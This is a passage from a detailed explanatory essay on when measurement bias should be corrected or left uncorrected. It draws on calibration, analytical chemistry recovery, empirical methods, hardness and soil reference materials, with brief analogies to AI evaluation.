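Suppose the cook weighs a loaf before and after baking to find how much water it has lost. Both weights are 5 g too low, so the bias cancels when the cook subtracts one from the other, leaving only the 1 g of scatter in each weight. The true standard uncertainty of the difference is √2 × 1 g, or 1.4 g. Anyone who receives the two uncorrected weights, each with an uncertainty of 5.2 g, and combines them in the usual way gets √2 × 5.2 g, or 7.3 g, which is about five times the true value.

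For a long sum, the combined uncertainty comes out too small instead, as it did with the ten voltmeter readings. The spread of independent errors in a sum grows with the square root of the number of weighings, while a fixed shift grows in proportion to that number. In a difference, a fixed shift cancels out.

Treating the errors as fully correlated gives an interval wide enough to include the true total for a sum, but for the loaf it gives an uncertainty of zero, which ignores the scatter. The user would have to know how much of the 5.2 g is bias and how much is scatter, which a single figure doesn't show.

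This matters most for calibration certificates, since laboratories use the values on them in their own calculations. Klauenberg and colleagues conclude that certificates should not pair an uncorrected value with this kind of uncertainty. van der Veen and colleagues go further and state that no method of giving an uncertainty for an uncorrected value is consistent with the GUM. If a laboratory gives one anyway, they want its report to state the inconsistency and cite the publication whose method the laboratory followed.

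The asymmetric interval of Phillips et al. avoids most of this trouble because it keeps the bias separate. When two biases affect the same result, the laboratory adds them with their signs. The machine's bias of −4.0 micrometres and the temperature bias of +6.5 partly cancel, leaving +2.5. The standard uncertainties of 5.3 and 8.0 combine in the usual way to give 9.6, so the final interval extends 16.7 micrometres above the reading and 21.7 below it. Someone who uses the result later can add a third bias in the same way. The laboratory has to be careful only when two biases overlap. It then estimates the overlap and subtracts it to avoid counting it twice.

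Van der Veen et al. cite a simulation, with 125,000 runs, that compared the sensible combinations of correcting for bias and widening the uncertainty over a range of biases. It measured how often the reported interval contained the true value. Estimating the bias and always correcting for it, even when it seemed insignificant, did best throughout.

### The effect on pass-or-fail decisions

A factory may care less about the interval than about whether an instrument passes inspection. In *Measurement models involving additive or multiplicative corrections*, Bošnjaković, Karahodžić and colleagues (2021) calculated how three ways of treating a correction would affect the decision to pass or fail an instrument. They used a real calibration certificate for a vacuum gauge, which measures low pressures, and assumed that its readings had to be accurate to 0.5 percent.

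A laboratory calibrates the gauge by comparing it with a reference gauge, whose reading needs a small correction, for example because the two gauges are at different heights. Bošnjaković et al. set this correction at 0.05 percent of the pressure, a tenth of the tolerance, with an expanded uncertainty of 1 pascal (Pa), and consider three cases. In the first, the laboratory applies the correction and includes its uncertainty. In the second, it leaves the correction out and widens the uncertainty to compensate, which they call poor but common practice. In the third, it ignores both the correction and its uncertainty, which they call bad practice.

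They then calculated the probability that the gauge meets the specification at each pressure:

| Pressure | Corrected | Uncorrected, wider uncertainty | Correction ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 Pa | 72.4% | 73.4% | 87.7% |
| 256 Pa | 74.5% | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| 403 Pa | 87.3% | 85.9% | 88.8% |
| 648 Pa | 89.2% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| 979 Pa | 87.1% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| 1,611 Pa | 99.3% | 98.3% | 98.6% |

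At pressures of about 2,500 Pa and above, the probability was 100 percent in all three cases. A laboratory that used the gauge only at those pressures could have skipped the correction without changing any decision, which supports the practitioners at least for that part of the range.

At lower pressures, the choice can change whether the gauge passes. Suppose, for illustration, that the gauge's owner requires a probability of at least 85 percent at each pressure. At 161 Pa, the gauge fails if the laboratory corrects and passes if the laboratory ignores the correction. At 979 Pa, it passes if the laboratory corrects and fails in both other cases.

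Leaving out the correction can make the gauge look better or worse, depending on the gauge's own error. At 256 Pa it looks better, because it reads 0.20 percent low against the uncorrected reference and 0.25 percent low against the corrected one. At 979 Pa it looks worse, reading 0.17 percent high against the uncorrected reference and 0.12 percent high against the corrected one. Widening the uncertainty instead of correcting doesn't reliably make the decision more cautious, since at 256 Pa the gauge is more likely to pass with the wider uncertainty than with the correction.

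The largest change in the table, from 72.4 to 87.7 percent at 161 Pa, comes almost entirely from dropping the correction's 1 Pa of uncertainty. The correction itself is only 0.08 Pa there. In the second case, where the laboratory leaves out the correction but keeps its uncertainty, the probability rises by only one percentage point. At this pressure, a laboratory that wants to save effort would therefore do much less damage by omitting the correction than by omitting its uncertainty.

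Bošnjaković and colleagues conclude that a general rule is hard to establish, because the effect depends on the data, the model and the assumptions. To know that leaving out a correction is harmless for a particular gauge, a laboratory has to work out what the correction would have changed, which takes the same information as applying the correction.

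## Leaving bias uncorrected because the correction is unreliable

A laboratory with plenty of money may still not know its bias well enough to correct it. If its estimate of the bias is poor enough, the correction can move the result further from the truth. This especially worries chemists, because they often lose part of the substance they are trying to measure and can't be sure how much.

Eurachem's leaflet sets out a series of decisions for them. A chemist who finds a small bias can ignore it, since removing or correcting it would use up resources for nothing. If the bias matters but the chemist can't remove its cause, and no regulation requires or forbids a correction, the chemist has to consider four things:

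- whether anyone understands the cause of the bias
- whether the laboratory can determine its size reliably
- whether the same correction suits every kind of sample the method covers
- whether correcting would usefully reduce the uncertainty

Eurachem's firmest advice is that chemists should not correct for a bias whose size they can't determine reliably. If they don't know the cause, Eurachem says only that correction "cannot be generally recommended". The cause matters because a chemist who doesn't know why a method reads 10 percent low has little reason to expect the same 10 percent in the next sample.

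Kadis (2008), in *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty in analytical chemistry*, gives a similar list of conditions. Correction is well justified if the bias is significant, its cause is understood, the estimate of it is accurate and correcting it would usefully reduce the uncertainty. Correction is unjustified if none of these conditions holds, and the decision is harder when only some of them do.

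### The break-even rule

Whether correcting reduces the error is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let b be the true bias, s the standard deviation of the readings, and u(b) the standard uncertainty of the laboratory's estimate of b. If the laboratory leaves its readings alone, their average squared error is

s² + b²

If it subtracts its estimate of the bias, the bias itself cancels on average, but any error in the estimate goes into the result. As long as that error averages zero and has nothing to do with the scatter in the readings, the average squared error becomes

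s² + u²(b)

The scatter is the same with or without the correction, so correcting helps when the bias b is larger than its uncertainty u(b) and makes the result worse when b is smaller. Eurachem likewise says that a correction makes sense only if its uncertainty is smaller than the uncertainty from leaving it out.

A correction doesn't have to be precise to reduce error. Suppose a bias is 6 units and the laboratory's estimate of it has a standard uncertainty of 3. Although the estimate is poor, correcting still cuts the bias's contribution to the expected squared error from 36 to 9.

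But the laboratory doesn't know b and has only an estimate of it. If the true bias is zero, noise will still make the estimate larger in magnitude than its standard uncertainty about a third of the time. A laboratory that applied the rule directly to its estimates would then correct for a bias that doesn't exist.

Chemists therefore usually apply a stricter test, treating a bias as significant only if the estimate is at least about twice its standard uncertainty. But this test can also reject corrections that would reduce error. If the true bias is 1.5 times u(b), correcting would cut its contribution to the squared error by more than half, but the estimate will pass the test only about 31 percent of the time.

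The break-even rule may seem to contradict the formula from the voltmeter example, under which leaving out a correction always increases the expected squared error. That formula treats the estimate as everything the laboratory knows about the bias. Often the laboratory knows more. If similar methods have usually had small biases, a large estimate from one shaky experiment is probably too large. Suppose the biases of such methods are spread around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of t. The best correction is then only part of the estimated bias:

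t² / (t² + u²(b))

If t and u(b) are equal, the laboratory should correct for half the estimate. If the estimate is very precise, the laboratory should correct for nearly all of it. Eurachem's leaflet doesn't list partial correction as an option, but the formula shows that a doubtful estimate can still be useful for one.

### Recovery and spiking

The main example in chemistry is recovery (R), the fraction of a substance in a sample that a method extracts and presents for measurement. If a method recovers 80 percent of a pesticide, the chemist can correct the raw result by dividing it by 0.8, but R is hard to determine.

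One way to estimate a method's bias is to analyse a reference material, a sample of similar composition that contains a known amount of the substance being measured. *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement* (Thompson, Ellison and colleagues, 1999), written for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), explains that this often isn't enough, partly because few such materials exist. Those for food also have to be dried and finely powdered to keep them stable and uniform, and a method may not extract the same share of the substance from a dry powder as from fresh food.

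Chemists more often use spiking, which means adding a known amount of the substance to a sample and seeing how much of it the method detects. In an invented example, some spinach contains 100 micrograms of a pesticide per kilogram, though the chemist doesn't know this. The method detects 60. The chemist adds another 100 micrograms per kilogram to a second portion of the same spinach, and the method detects 145. The difference is 85, so the method has recovered 85 percent of the added pesticide. Dividing 60 by 0.85 gives a corrected result of about 71, but the true value is 100.

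The correction is too small because the method extracts the added pesticide more easily than the pesticide that was already there. Some of the original pesticide may have bonded chemically to the plant, while the added pesticide has had little time to do so. The method actually recovered 60 percent of the original pesticide, but an analyst could not learn that by measuring how much of the added pesticide it recovered.

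Chemists can avoid this problem for some substances. When measuring traces of a metal, they can use harsh reagents to destroy the plant material completely, which turns the original and the added metal into the same simple ions, but the same treatment could destroy a pesticide. Even the best kind of spike, a version of the substance made with heavier atoms, may not mix with any of the substance that is bound to the sample.

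The corrected result of 71 is still better than the raw result of 60. As long as the recovery of the spike is between the true recovery and 100 percent, the corrected result will be between the raw result and the truth. But the stated uncertainty will be too small. A chemist who repeated the spiking many times might find a recovery of 85 percent with a standard uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and report about 71 ± 5. That interval is far below the true value of 100, and more spiking would only make it narrower.

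Thompson and colleagues want chemists who suspect this problem to estimate how much it biases the recovery and include that estimate in the uncertainty. But they think the bound part can't be validly corrected for, and that the certificate should state that the result covers only the "available" substance. Such a certificate is honest, but it doesn't give the total amount of pesticide in the spinach.

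Corrections based on other stand-ins can be too large or too small. When chemists measure many substances at once, they may add a single related compound, called an internal standard, and assume that the method recovers everything else equally well. This is cheaper than spiking with each substance, and pure samples of some substances may not be available. But if the method recovers a smaller share of the internal standard than of the substance being measured, the correction will be too large.

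### Applying a recovery to a different sample

A recovery that is accurate for one sample can be wrong for another because the matrix, the material surrounding the substance being measured, is different. This problem, called matrix mismatch, is worst when the materials are very different, but Thompson and colleagues point out that even two specimens of cow's liver may not behave alike. Eurachem's *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* (2026) gives the example of tomatoes, whose ripeness can affect the measurement of some pesticides in a way that is hard to model.

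A chemist could avoid the mismatch by spiking every sample, but this is often too expensive. The IUPAC guidelines suggest instead measuring recovery in a varied set of specimens, probably at least ten. For liver, these might come from animals of different ages, sexes and breeds. The standard deviation of the recoveries is then the main part of the uncertainty in R.

Suppose ten livers have an average recovery of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The average has a standard uncertainty of only 0.08/√10, or about 0.025, but the next liver's recovery could easily be 0.72 or 0.88. The chemist therefore has to use 0.08 as the standard uncertainty of that liver's recovery, and studying a hundred more livers wouldn't make it much smaller. Likewise, AI evaluators who used an elicitation gap measured on some tasks to correct scores on others would need to know how much the gap varies between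 tasks.

Recovery also depends on how much of the substance is present. At very low concentrations, much of it may stick to the glassware or the sample, so recovery is close to zero. At higher concentrations, those surfaces fill up, the rest passes through, and recovery rises towards 100 percent.

This can make a corrected result much less accurate than the raw reading. In another invented example, surfaces always hold back 2 units of a substance. A sample containing 4 units gives a reading of 2, a recovery of 50 percent, while a sample containing 100 units gives a reading of 98. If the chemist measures recovery on the first sample and uses it to correct the second, the result is 98/0.5 = 196, which is 96 units too high, whereas the raw reading was only 2 units too low.

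Adding 2 units would have been right for both samples. A chemist has to know whether a bias is a fixed amount or a percentage before correcting for it. Chemists who can't measure recovery across the whole range can measure it at the level that matters most, such as a legal limit, but they then need a larger uncertainty for other levels.

### The arguments over recovery

Thompson and colleagues accept that there seems to be a strong case both for and against correcting. They list several arguments against it. Spikes can come out too easily, and recoveries can vary between samples. A recovery slightly below 100 percent may be due to chance, in which case correcting for it adds error. A corrected result usually has a large stated uncertainty, which may make a bad impression on people who don't know the problems of chemical analysis and weaken the credibility of science when the law relies on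 it. Some laws also assume uncorrected results.

The argument for correcting is that an analysis is meant to estimate how much of the substance is present, and a chemist who ignores heavy losses isn't doing that. Laboratories that lose different amounts also can't compare their uncorrected results. Correcting for recovery is the same in principle as using internal standards or heavier isotopes, which chemists already accept. The correction is uncertain, but the laboratory can estimate that uncertainty and include it in the uncertainty of the result.

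The argument about appearances is weaker than it looks. Suppose the raw result is 70 units with a standard uncertainty of 2.1, and the recovery is 0.70 with a standard uncertainty of 0.07. (These numbers are invented.) The corrected result is 70/0.70 = 100. Its relative uncertainty comes from

u/100 = √((2.1/70)² + (0.07/0.70)²) = √(0.03² + 0.10²) = 0.104

So u is 10.4, and with k = 2 the chemist reports 100 ± 21. The raw result, 70 ± 4.2, looks five times as precise.

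The raw result's uncertainty of ± 4.2 looks smaller than the corrected result's only because it leaves out the bias. For the true value to be as low as 74.2, the top of the raw interval, the recovery would have to be about 94 percent, which is about 3.5 standard uncertainties above the measured recovery. Thompson and colleagues reply that ± 4.2 would be the right uncertainty only for a method that defines its own measurand. For any other method, a realistic uncertainty has to include the bias, which makes it at least comparable to the uncertainty of the corrected result.

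They describe a simple way to include it, which is to add the missing correction to the expanded uncertainty:

| What the chemist reports | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw result, bias left out | 70 ± 4.2 | 65.8 to 74.2 |
| Raw result, correction of 30 added to U | 70 ± 34.2 | 35.8 to 104.2 |
| Corrected result | 100 ± 21 | 79 to 121 |

Thompson and colleagues call the widened interval pessimistic. In this example its upper limit is also too low, because the widening allows for the size of the correction but not for the uncertainty in it. The interval includes values around 40, which are almost impossible, yet if the errors are normally distributed, there is about a one in three chance that the true value is above 104.2.

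Correcting is clearly right here because the bias is 30 units and the correction's standard uncertainty is 10. This is true even though the recovery is known only to within 10 percent, which many people would call unreliable.

Suppose the recovery is 0.97 with a standard uncertainty of 0.05, and the raw result is 97 with a standard uncertainty of 2.9. The apparent bias is 3 units, and the correction would have a standard uncertainty of about 5. The corrected result is 100 ± 12. If the true recovery is 0.97, the typical error is about 4 units without the correction and 6 with it.

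The chemist still can't report 97 ± 5.8 as if the recovery had been perfect. The experiment is so imprecise that any measured recovery between 0.90 and 1.10 would not have differed significantly from 1. Thompson and colleagues want the uncertainty in R included even when the result isn't corrected, which gives about 97 ± 11, an interval almost as wide as the corrected one.

*Effect of non-significant proportional bias in the final measurement uncertainty* (Maroto, Boqué and colleagues, 2003) reports simulations in which laboratories that ignored a non-significant bias could understate their uncertainty once the bias contributed more than 20 percent of the total. The understatement was especially bad above 50 percent.

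A laboratory is also less likely to find a significant bias if its experiment is poor, because a larger uncertainty in R makes any bias look less significant. In an example from Eurachem's 2026 guide, a laboratory measures phosphate in two samples of river water. It adds 30 micrograms per litre to the first, which already contains about 35, and analyses it sixteen times before and after. The recovery is 103.6 percent. It adds only 10 to the second, which already contains about 55, and gets 88.8 percent from far fewer analyses. The average recovery is 96.2 percent with a standard uncertainty of 10 percentage points, so the bias is far from significant.

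Eurachem notes that the uncertainty falls to 1.5 points if the laboratory uses only the first sample. The recovery is then 3.6 points above 100. That difference is about 2.4 times its standard uncertainty, so it is significant by the usual test. Including the bad experiment hid this bias and reversed its apparent direction.

### Correcting each run

O'Donnell and Hibbert (2005), in *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty*, ran the simulation that van der Veen and colleagues cite. Always correcting did best, even for small biases. This is consistent with the case where R was 0.97, because the simulation scored each strategy by how often the stated interval contained the true value, while the break-even rule concerns how close the result is to that value. Correcting for a tiny bias can push a result slightly further from the truth, but its interval is wide enough to allow for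 that. If the true recovery is 0.97 and the chemist reports the raw result ± 5.8, the interval contains the true value only about 83 percent of the time. Someone who needs a trustworthy interval therefore has more reason to correct than someone who needs only the closest single number.

O'Donnell and Hibbert found that when a laboratory doesn't correct a significant bias, the best way to widen the uncertainty is to add the size of the bias to the usual expanded uncertainty.

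Their proposal concerned the bias of a single run, meaning one batch of samples that a laboratory analyses together. The laboratory would analyse a certified reference material once in each run and correct the whole run by the difference. Kadis objected in a comment published in 2007, and repeated the main points in the 2008 thesis. Without the correction, a result's uncertainty is made up of

u² = σ² + σ²(run) + σ²(lab) + u²(method)

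Here σ is the scatter of repeated readings within a run, and the other terms cover differences between runs, between laboratories and between methods. Correcting for the run's bias removes those three terms but brings in new ones:

u²(corrected) = 2σ² + u²(reference) + u²(mismatch)

Correcting a result with a single reading of a reference material counts the scatter twice, because that reading is as noisy as the one it corrects. The certified value also has its own uncertainty, and the reference material may not behave like the sample. Kadis expects these added uncertainties to cancel most of the benefit of the correction.

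With invented values of 2 for σ, 1.5 for runs, 1 for laboratories and 1 for the method, the uncorrected uncertainty is 2.9. If the reference value contributes 0.5 and the mismatch 1, the corrected uncertainty is slightly higher, at 3.0. This result depends heavily on analysing the reference material only once. With four analyses, the 2σ² term becomes 1.25σ² and the corrected uncertainty falls to 2.5. Kadis's calculation is therefore a good argument against a correction based on a single analysis of the reference material, but a much weaker one against correcting each run.

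Kadis also argues that the bias of a run isn't really systematic, because it differs from one run to the next. A commercial laboratory needs results that are good enough for their purpose, so it doesn't need to put great effort into finding a bias that doesn't affect that purpose.

*Reply to "Do we really need to account for run bias"* (O'Donnell and Hibbert, 2007) argues unequivocally that we do, because the GUM requires correction for all recognised systematic effects. O'Donnell and Hibbert add that their method gives a realistic uncertainty, not merely a "safe" one. But clause 3.2.4 of the GUM covers only significant effects, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a run's bias is significant.

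The answer seems to depend on how people use the results. If a customer sends twenty samples and the laboratory analyses them in one run, the same shift affects all twenty, and averaging the results won't remove it. If an agency averages results from hundreds of runs, the shifts mostly cancel. *A study of the conditions of measurement required to evaluate bias* (2013) supports O'Donnell and Hibbert on the first point. Using data from a programme that tests laboratories over many rounds, it concludes that a laboratory's overall bias is not enough to account for the effects in each run.

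Kadis does not oppose corrections in general, and in the same thesis criticises chemists for treating a well-known bias as if it were unknown. Chemists calibrate pH meters with solutions of known pH. They find the pH of some of these solutions by comparing them with one whose pH is known more accurately, and a small voltage where the two liquids meet shifts the result. IUPAC's recommendations on pH treat this shift as an unknown amount within ± 0.01, which helps raise the expanded uncertainty to 0.015.

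Kadis argues that this would be reasonable only if nobody knew which two solutions the chemist was comparing. For one common pair, five values based on nearly 30 years of research give an average shift of 0.008, eight times its standard uncertainty of 0.001. Correcting for this bias would reduce the expanded uncertainty from 0.015 to 0.006. Kadis accepts that chemists don't have such good data for other pairs.

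### Medical laboratories

The Singapore Accreditation Council's *A Guide on Measurement Uncertainty in Medical Testing* (2025) uses the same significance test. A laboratory compares its average result for a reference material with the accepted value. If the difference is not significant at the 95 percent level, the laboratory doesn't correct for it, but may include an uncertainty for it. If the difference is significant, the laboratory should investigate and, if possible, remove the bias or recalibrate the test.

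The council allows laboratories to ignore the uncertainty of the bias if it is less than a tenth of the random uncertainty, which is harmless because including it would raise the total by only about 0.5 percent. The council also warns that correcting for a significant bias will increase the combined uncertainty. As with recovery, this is true only if the comparison is with an uncertainty that leaves the bias out.

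ISO's technical specification *Medical laboratories* (2019) assumes that laboratories have already eliminated any known bias large enough to matter medically. *Measurement Uncertainty Guide* (Gulati and Becker, 2026) notes that the current accreditation standard refers laboratories to this specification for details. But *Uncertainty in How to Calculate Measurement Uncertainty* (Westgard, 2021) points out that the specification gives no formula for a significant bias that a laboratory can neither remove nor correct, a common situation in medicine.

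Westgard's solution is to leave the reported value alone and shift the interval, as Phillips and colleagues do.

Even a bias that a laboratory considers insignificant can affect how it treats results near a legal limit. Bozdayi, Bozdayı and Çakırca (2025), in *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty results calculated by two different methods*, studied blood alcohol tests at a Turkish hospital, where the limit for private drivers is 50 milligrams per decilitre. They calculated the uncertainty with a Nordic handbook's method, which always includes bias, and with ISO's, which let them leave it out because outside checks had shown no significant bias. The expanded uncertainty at the limit was ± 6.98 by the first method and ± 5.47 by the second. Of the 6,807 results the laboratory reported over two years, 42 were within the wider range and 31 within the narrower one, so 11 results were too close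 to the limit to be sure which side they were on by the first method but not by the second.

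## When the method defines what is measured

A chemist who loses part of a pesticide while extracting it from spinach gets a biased result, because the spinach contains a definite amount of pesticide however anyone measures it. But the amount of fat a chemist can extract from a food depends on the solvent, so there is no true amount of "extractable fat" independent of the solvent used.

Thompson and colleagues therefore distinguish between rational and empirical methods. A rational method measures a quantity that exists independently of the method and that other methods could also measure, such as the total pesticide in the spinach. An empirical method defines its own measurand, which is whatever the prescribed procedure yields. They accept using an empirical method as a reason not to correct a result. Unlike cost or an unreliable correction, this reason implies that the method has no bias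 to correct.

### Hardness, soil and protein

Hardness is JCGM's example of a property that nobody can put a number on without referring to a method. A machine presses a hard point into a block of metal and measures the depth of the dent. On one common scale, Rockwell C, the operator averages the depths of five dents and calculates

hardness = 100 − depth/0.002 mm

In JCGM's example, the average depth is 0.072 mm, so the hardness is 100 − 36 = 64. Other written standards define other scales, which can give the same block a different number. None of these numbers is closer than the others to the block's real hardness, because hardness has no unit independent of these procedures.

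Soil is a more complicated case, because the same jar can have both kinds of quantity. NIST sells powdered soil that laboratories use to check their methods. NIST's *Certificate of Analysis Standard Reference Material 2711a Montana II Soil* covers soil from a farm field near a former smelter in East Helena, and NIST's *Certificate of Analysis Standard Reference Material 2710a Montana I Soil* covers soil from near Butte. Both give the total amount of each metal. If chemists use acids to dissolve all of a soil, the mixture has to include hydrofluoric acid, which breaks down silicate minerals. Both certificates also give the amounts that six laboratories extracted with leaching procedures from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which dissolve only part of the soil:

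| Soil and metal | Total (mg/kg) | Leached, median (mg/kg) | Share leached |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Helena, lead | 1,400 | 1,300 | 91% |
| East Helena, chromium | 52.3 | 15 | 29% |
| Butte, lead | 5,520 | 5,100 | 93% |
| Butte, chromium | 23 | 10 | 41% |

(The shares are NIST's own and differ slightly from what the rounded medians give.)

Total chromium is a rational quantity. NIST measured it in the East Helena soil by averaging the results of two methods that work on different physical principles. Leachable chromium is an empirical quantity, defined as the amount that comes out when a laboratory follows the EPA's procedure.

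Protein is harder to classify. Food chemists often use the Kjeldahl method, which measures nitrogen and multiplies it by a conversion factor. The factor depends on the type of food, and CCQM (2019), the international committee for measurement standards in chemistry and biology, reports that food-standards officials were still discussing which factor was correct. If a wheat flour contained 2.0 g of nitrogen per 100 g, the general factor of 6.25 would give 12.5 g of protein, and the factor of 5.7 often used for wheat would give 11.4 g. According to Eurachem/CITAC's *Quality in Analytical Chemistry* (2026), changing the factor changes the measurand, just as changing the solvent does for fat. On that view, both results are correct values of different quantities.

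### Why the method's bias is zero

A dictionary entry from chemistry's international union, IUPAC Gold Book's *measurement procedure bias*, divides the bias of an analysis into three parts, which come from the procedure, the laboratory and the run. A result is therefore

result = measurand + method bias + laboratory bias + run bias + random error

The method bias is the average result that the procedure would give if laboratories followed it exactly, minus the measurand. For the East Helena soil, we use the median of 15 mg/kg as that average. If the measurand is total chromium, the method bias is 15 − 52.3 = −37.3 mg/kg, so the method misses most of the chromium. Leachable chromium is defined as the amount that the procedure yields when a laboratory follows it exactly, so with that measurand the method bias is 15 − 15 = 0 for the same soil, acid and reading.

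Any procedure the EPA adopted instead would also have zero method bias, even one with a weaker acid that extracted only 8 mg/kg. Zero bias is therefore no evidence that a procedure is good at finding chromium. Thompson and colleagues describe such procedures as reproducible but "essentially arbitrary", and say they exist so that people can compare results.

In their calculations, they set the recovery of an empirical method to exactly 1, with no uncertainty. The amount extracted still varies a little from one analysis to the next, but the scatter of the results already includes this variation, so adding it separately would count it twice.

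### What a laboratory can still get wrong

Defining the quantity by the method removes only the method bias. As Eurachem's leaflet on bias also warns, a laboratory can still carry out the procedure badly. It might heat the acid too little or stop too early. In the East Helena study, six laboratories' results for leachable chromium ranged from 12 to 18 mg/kg. Some of this range is probably random, and some may arise because five laboratories used one EPA method and the sixth used another. But if a laboratory got 12 because it used the wrong temperature, its result would still be wrong, because leachable chromium is defined by the procedure as specified.

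To find its own bias, a laboratory needs a reference value that others obtained with the same procedure. The certified total of 52.3 mg/kg is unsuitable because a laboratory that followed the procedure perfectly would still get a result far below it. The median of 15 is a better guide, but it is rough because it comes from only six laboratories. Without such a value, a laboratory has to control the temperatures, times and amounts that the procedure prescribes, and estimate how much small departures from them would change the result.

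JCGM's hardness example shows that even a quantity defined by its measurement method can need a correction. National laboratories keep standard hardness machines, and other laboratories compare their machines with them by making dents in the same block. Suppose the national machine's dents are 0.002 mm deeper than those of a factory's machine (an invented figure). The factory then has to add 0.002 mm to its depths, which lowers the hardness in the example from 64 to 63. The GUM's rule about correcting for known effects applies to the factory's machine as it would to a voltmeter.

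The definition can also add uncertainty. JCGM's figures for the hardness example combine to a standard uncertainty of about 0.55 units. Nearly all of it comes from one contribution of 0.5 units, which covers the variability of the national machine and the incomplete definition of hardness. For example, if a written standard let operators press for anywhere between two and six seconds, they could all follow it exactly and still get different depths.

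### One procedure for everyone

Thompson and colleagues point out that calling a method empirical does not make results comparable. Results are equivalent only where everyone uses the same protocol, not just similar ones. They think that in fields where methods keep changing, only results corrected for recovery would be comparable. This limits the argument considerably, since two laboratories with slightly different extraction procedures could each claim to have no method bias and still disagree about the same sample.

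The measurement method defines the moisture content of grain. Countries measure it by drying the grain in an oven, but CCQM notes that national methods vary widely in both procedures and results. A buyer and seller in different countries could each follow their own national method correctly and disagree about how much water is in the shipment.

International standards therefore limit which procedures can define what is measured. The ISO definition that CCQM quotes requires a "documented and widely accepted measurement procedure". CCQM sets stricter conditions for the quantities it will cover, including international agreement on the method and a reference that stays stable over time. It rejects leachable metals in particulates because they meet neither condition. By these standards, a laboratory cannot remove a bias by declaring its in-house method empirical, and neither could an AI evaluator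 whose test setup nobody else uses.

The name of the quantity also has to show what the laboratory measured, as when a certificate for the spinach specifies that the result covers only the "available" pesticide. In the Montana certificates, NIST similarly separates the two kinds of figure by putting the leachable amounts in an appendix, where it states that the certified totals are the best estimates of how much of each element the soil contains.

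### A smaller uncertainty without new knowledge

Redefining a measurand can also shrink the stated uncertainty, as JCGM shows in clause 3.4.6 of the GUM's core text. Its example is a Zener standard, an electronic device that supplies a very steady voltage. Laboratories calibrate it against a superconducting device whose voltage depends on a frequency, which they can measure extremely well, and on the Josephson constant, a constant of nature. When the clause was written, nobody knew this constant's exact value in SI units, which include the volt. Laboratories had agreed to use a conventional value so that their voltages would at least be consistent with each other.

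In JCGM's example, a laboratory that reports the voltage in terms of the conventional value has a relative standard uncertainty of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.2 microvolts for a 10 V standard. Reporting the same voltage in volts raises the uncertainty to 4 × 10⁻⁷, or 4 microvolts.

The laboratory has done the same calibration and knows the same amount about the voltage in both cases. JCGM explains that the first report has, in effect, a different measurand, the ratio of the voltage to the adopted value of the standard. The Josephson constant is still uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't affect the ratio.

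The 2019 revision of the SI gave the Josephson constant an exact value, which differed from the conventional one by about one part in ten million. A source that a laboratory had reported as 10 V in conventional terms was about 1.1 microvolts higher in SI volts. That difference is more than five times the smaller standard uncertainty, but about a quarter of the larger one. Comparisons between Zener standards were unaffected, because the shift was the same for both. But anyone who had taken the smaller figure as the uncertainty in volts would have been far too confident.

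Chemists have a similar choice with pH. In theory, pH depends on the activity of hydrogen ions alone, which CCQM says no thermodynamically valid method can measure. Chemists therefore use a convention to calculate it. Since 2002, IUPAC's recommendations have also let them relate pH fully to SI units if they add an uncertainty for the convention.

### When the argument works

Whether a zero method bias helps depends on what the user wants to know. Calling the method empirical removes the bias relative to the quantity the method defines, but it doesn't change the difference between that quantity and the one the user wants.

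Sometimes M and W are the same. Eurachem/CITAC gives the example of lead extracted from toy paint by the procedure in a European safety standard. A manufacturer who wants to know how the paint performs in that test doesn't need a correction to total lead. Similarly, an engineer who orders steel with a Rockwell C hardness of 60 wants that hardness value. But if the engineer wants to know how fast the steel will wear, hardness is only indirect evidence. JCGM mentions equations that relate hardness to other properties, but these hold only for particular categories of material.

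For the Montana soils, different users want different things. A geologist may want the total chromium. The leaching result is then badly biased, and it may be difficult to correct. Suppose the geologist takes the shares leached from the East Helena soil and uses them to correct the results for Butte:

- For lead, 5,100/0.91 is about 5,600 mg/kg, close to the actual total of 5,520.
- For chromium, 10/0.29 is about 34 mg/kg, well above NIST's value of 23 ± 6.

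The correction works for lead but fails for chromium because the share that dissolves differs more between the two soils for chromium than for lead. The same problem arises when a recovery measured on one liver is applied to another.

A farmer may want to know how much lead a crop will take up, and a parent how much a child would absorb after swallowing some of the soil. Neither the total nor the leachable amount measures this, because roots and stomachs do not work like laboratory acids. EPA ran a separate study of the same two soils to set reference values for "bioaccessible" lead, using an extraction meant to show how much lead would dissolve in the digestive tract. That is closer to what the parent wants to know, but a laboratory procedure still defines it. Researchers have to compare the result with something outside the procedure, such as feeding studies in young pigs, to find out how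 well it predicts absorption, and the extraction can then be biased relative to that outside measure.

### Operationalism

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman took the idea behind empirical methods much further, arguing that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. This view became known as operationalism. On this view, measuring a length with a ruler and measuring it with light give two different concepts of length, because the operations are different. If Bridgman is right, all methods are empirical and none has method bias.

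The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) that operationalism would fill science with needless concepts. Mercury and alcohol thermometers would measure different quantities, and scientists could no longer state simple laws about temperature. Another common objection is that operationalism leaves no room for a better method. If a thermometer defines temperature, no other thermometer can be more accurate, because any new design would measure something else.

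These objections are convincing for temperature, but Bridgman had a good point about evidence. Two methods that agree wherever people have compared them may disagree elsewhere, so using one name for both results assumes that the agreement will continue. The shares of lead and chromium leached from the Montana soils show that this assumption can hold for one metal and fail for another.

Laboratories can decide whether the argument for leaving method bias uncorrected applies to a measurement without settling the general dispute. They can ask whether two properly performed methods could disagree without either being wrong. Two solvents can extract different amounts of fat without either result being wrong, so the argument works for fat. It doesn't work for nickel in steel, because if two methods give different amounts for the same piece, at least one of them is wrong.

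Even a leaching result is not purely a matter of definition, because the substance being measured exists outside the procedure. NIST gives the total thallium in the Butte soil as 1.52 mg/kg, but the median leaching result from three laboratories was 3.2 mg/kg. An acid cannot extract more thallium than the soil contains, so a chemist would conclude that there was an error somewhere, perhaps because something else in the solution added to the signal. If leachable thallium were simply the number that the procedure produces, 3.2 mg/kg could be correct.

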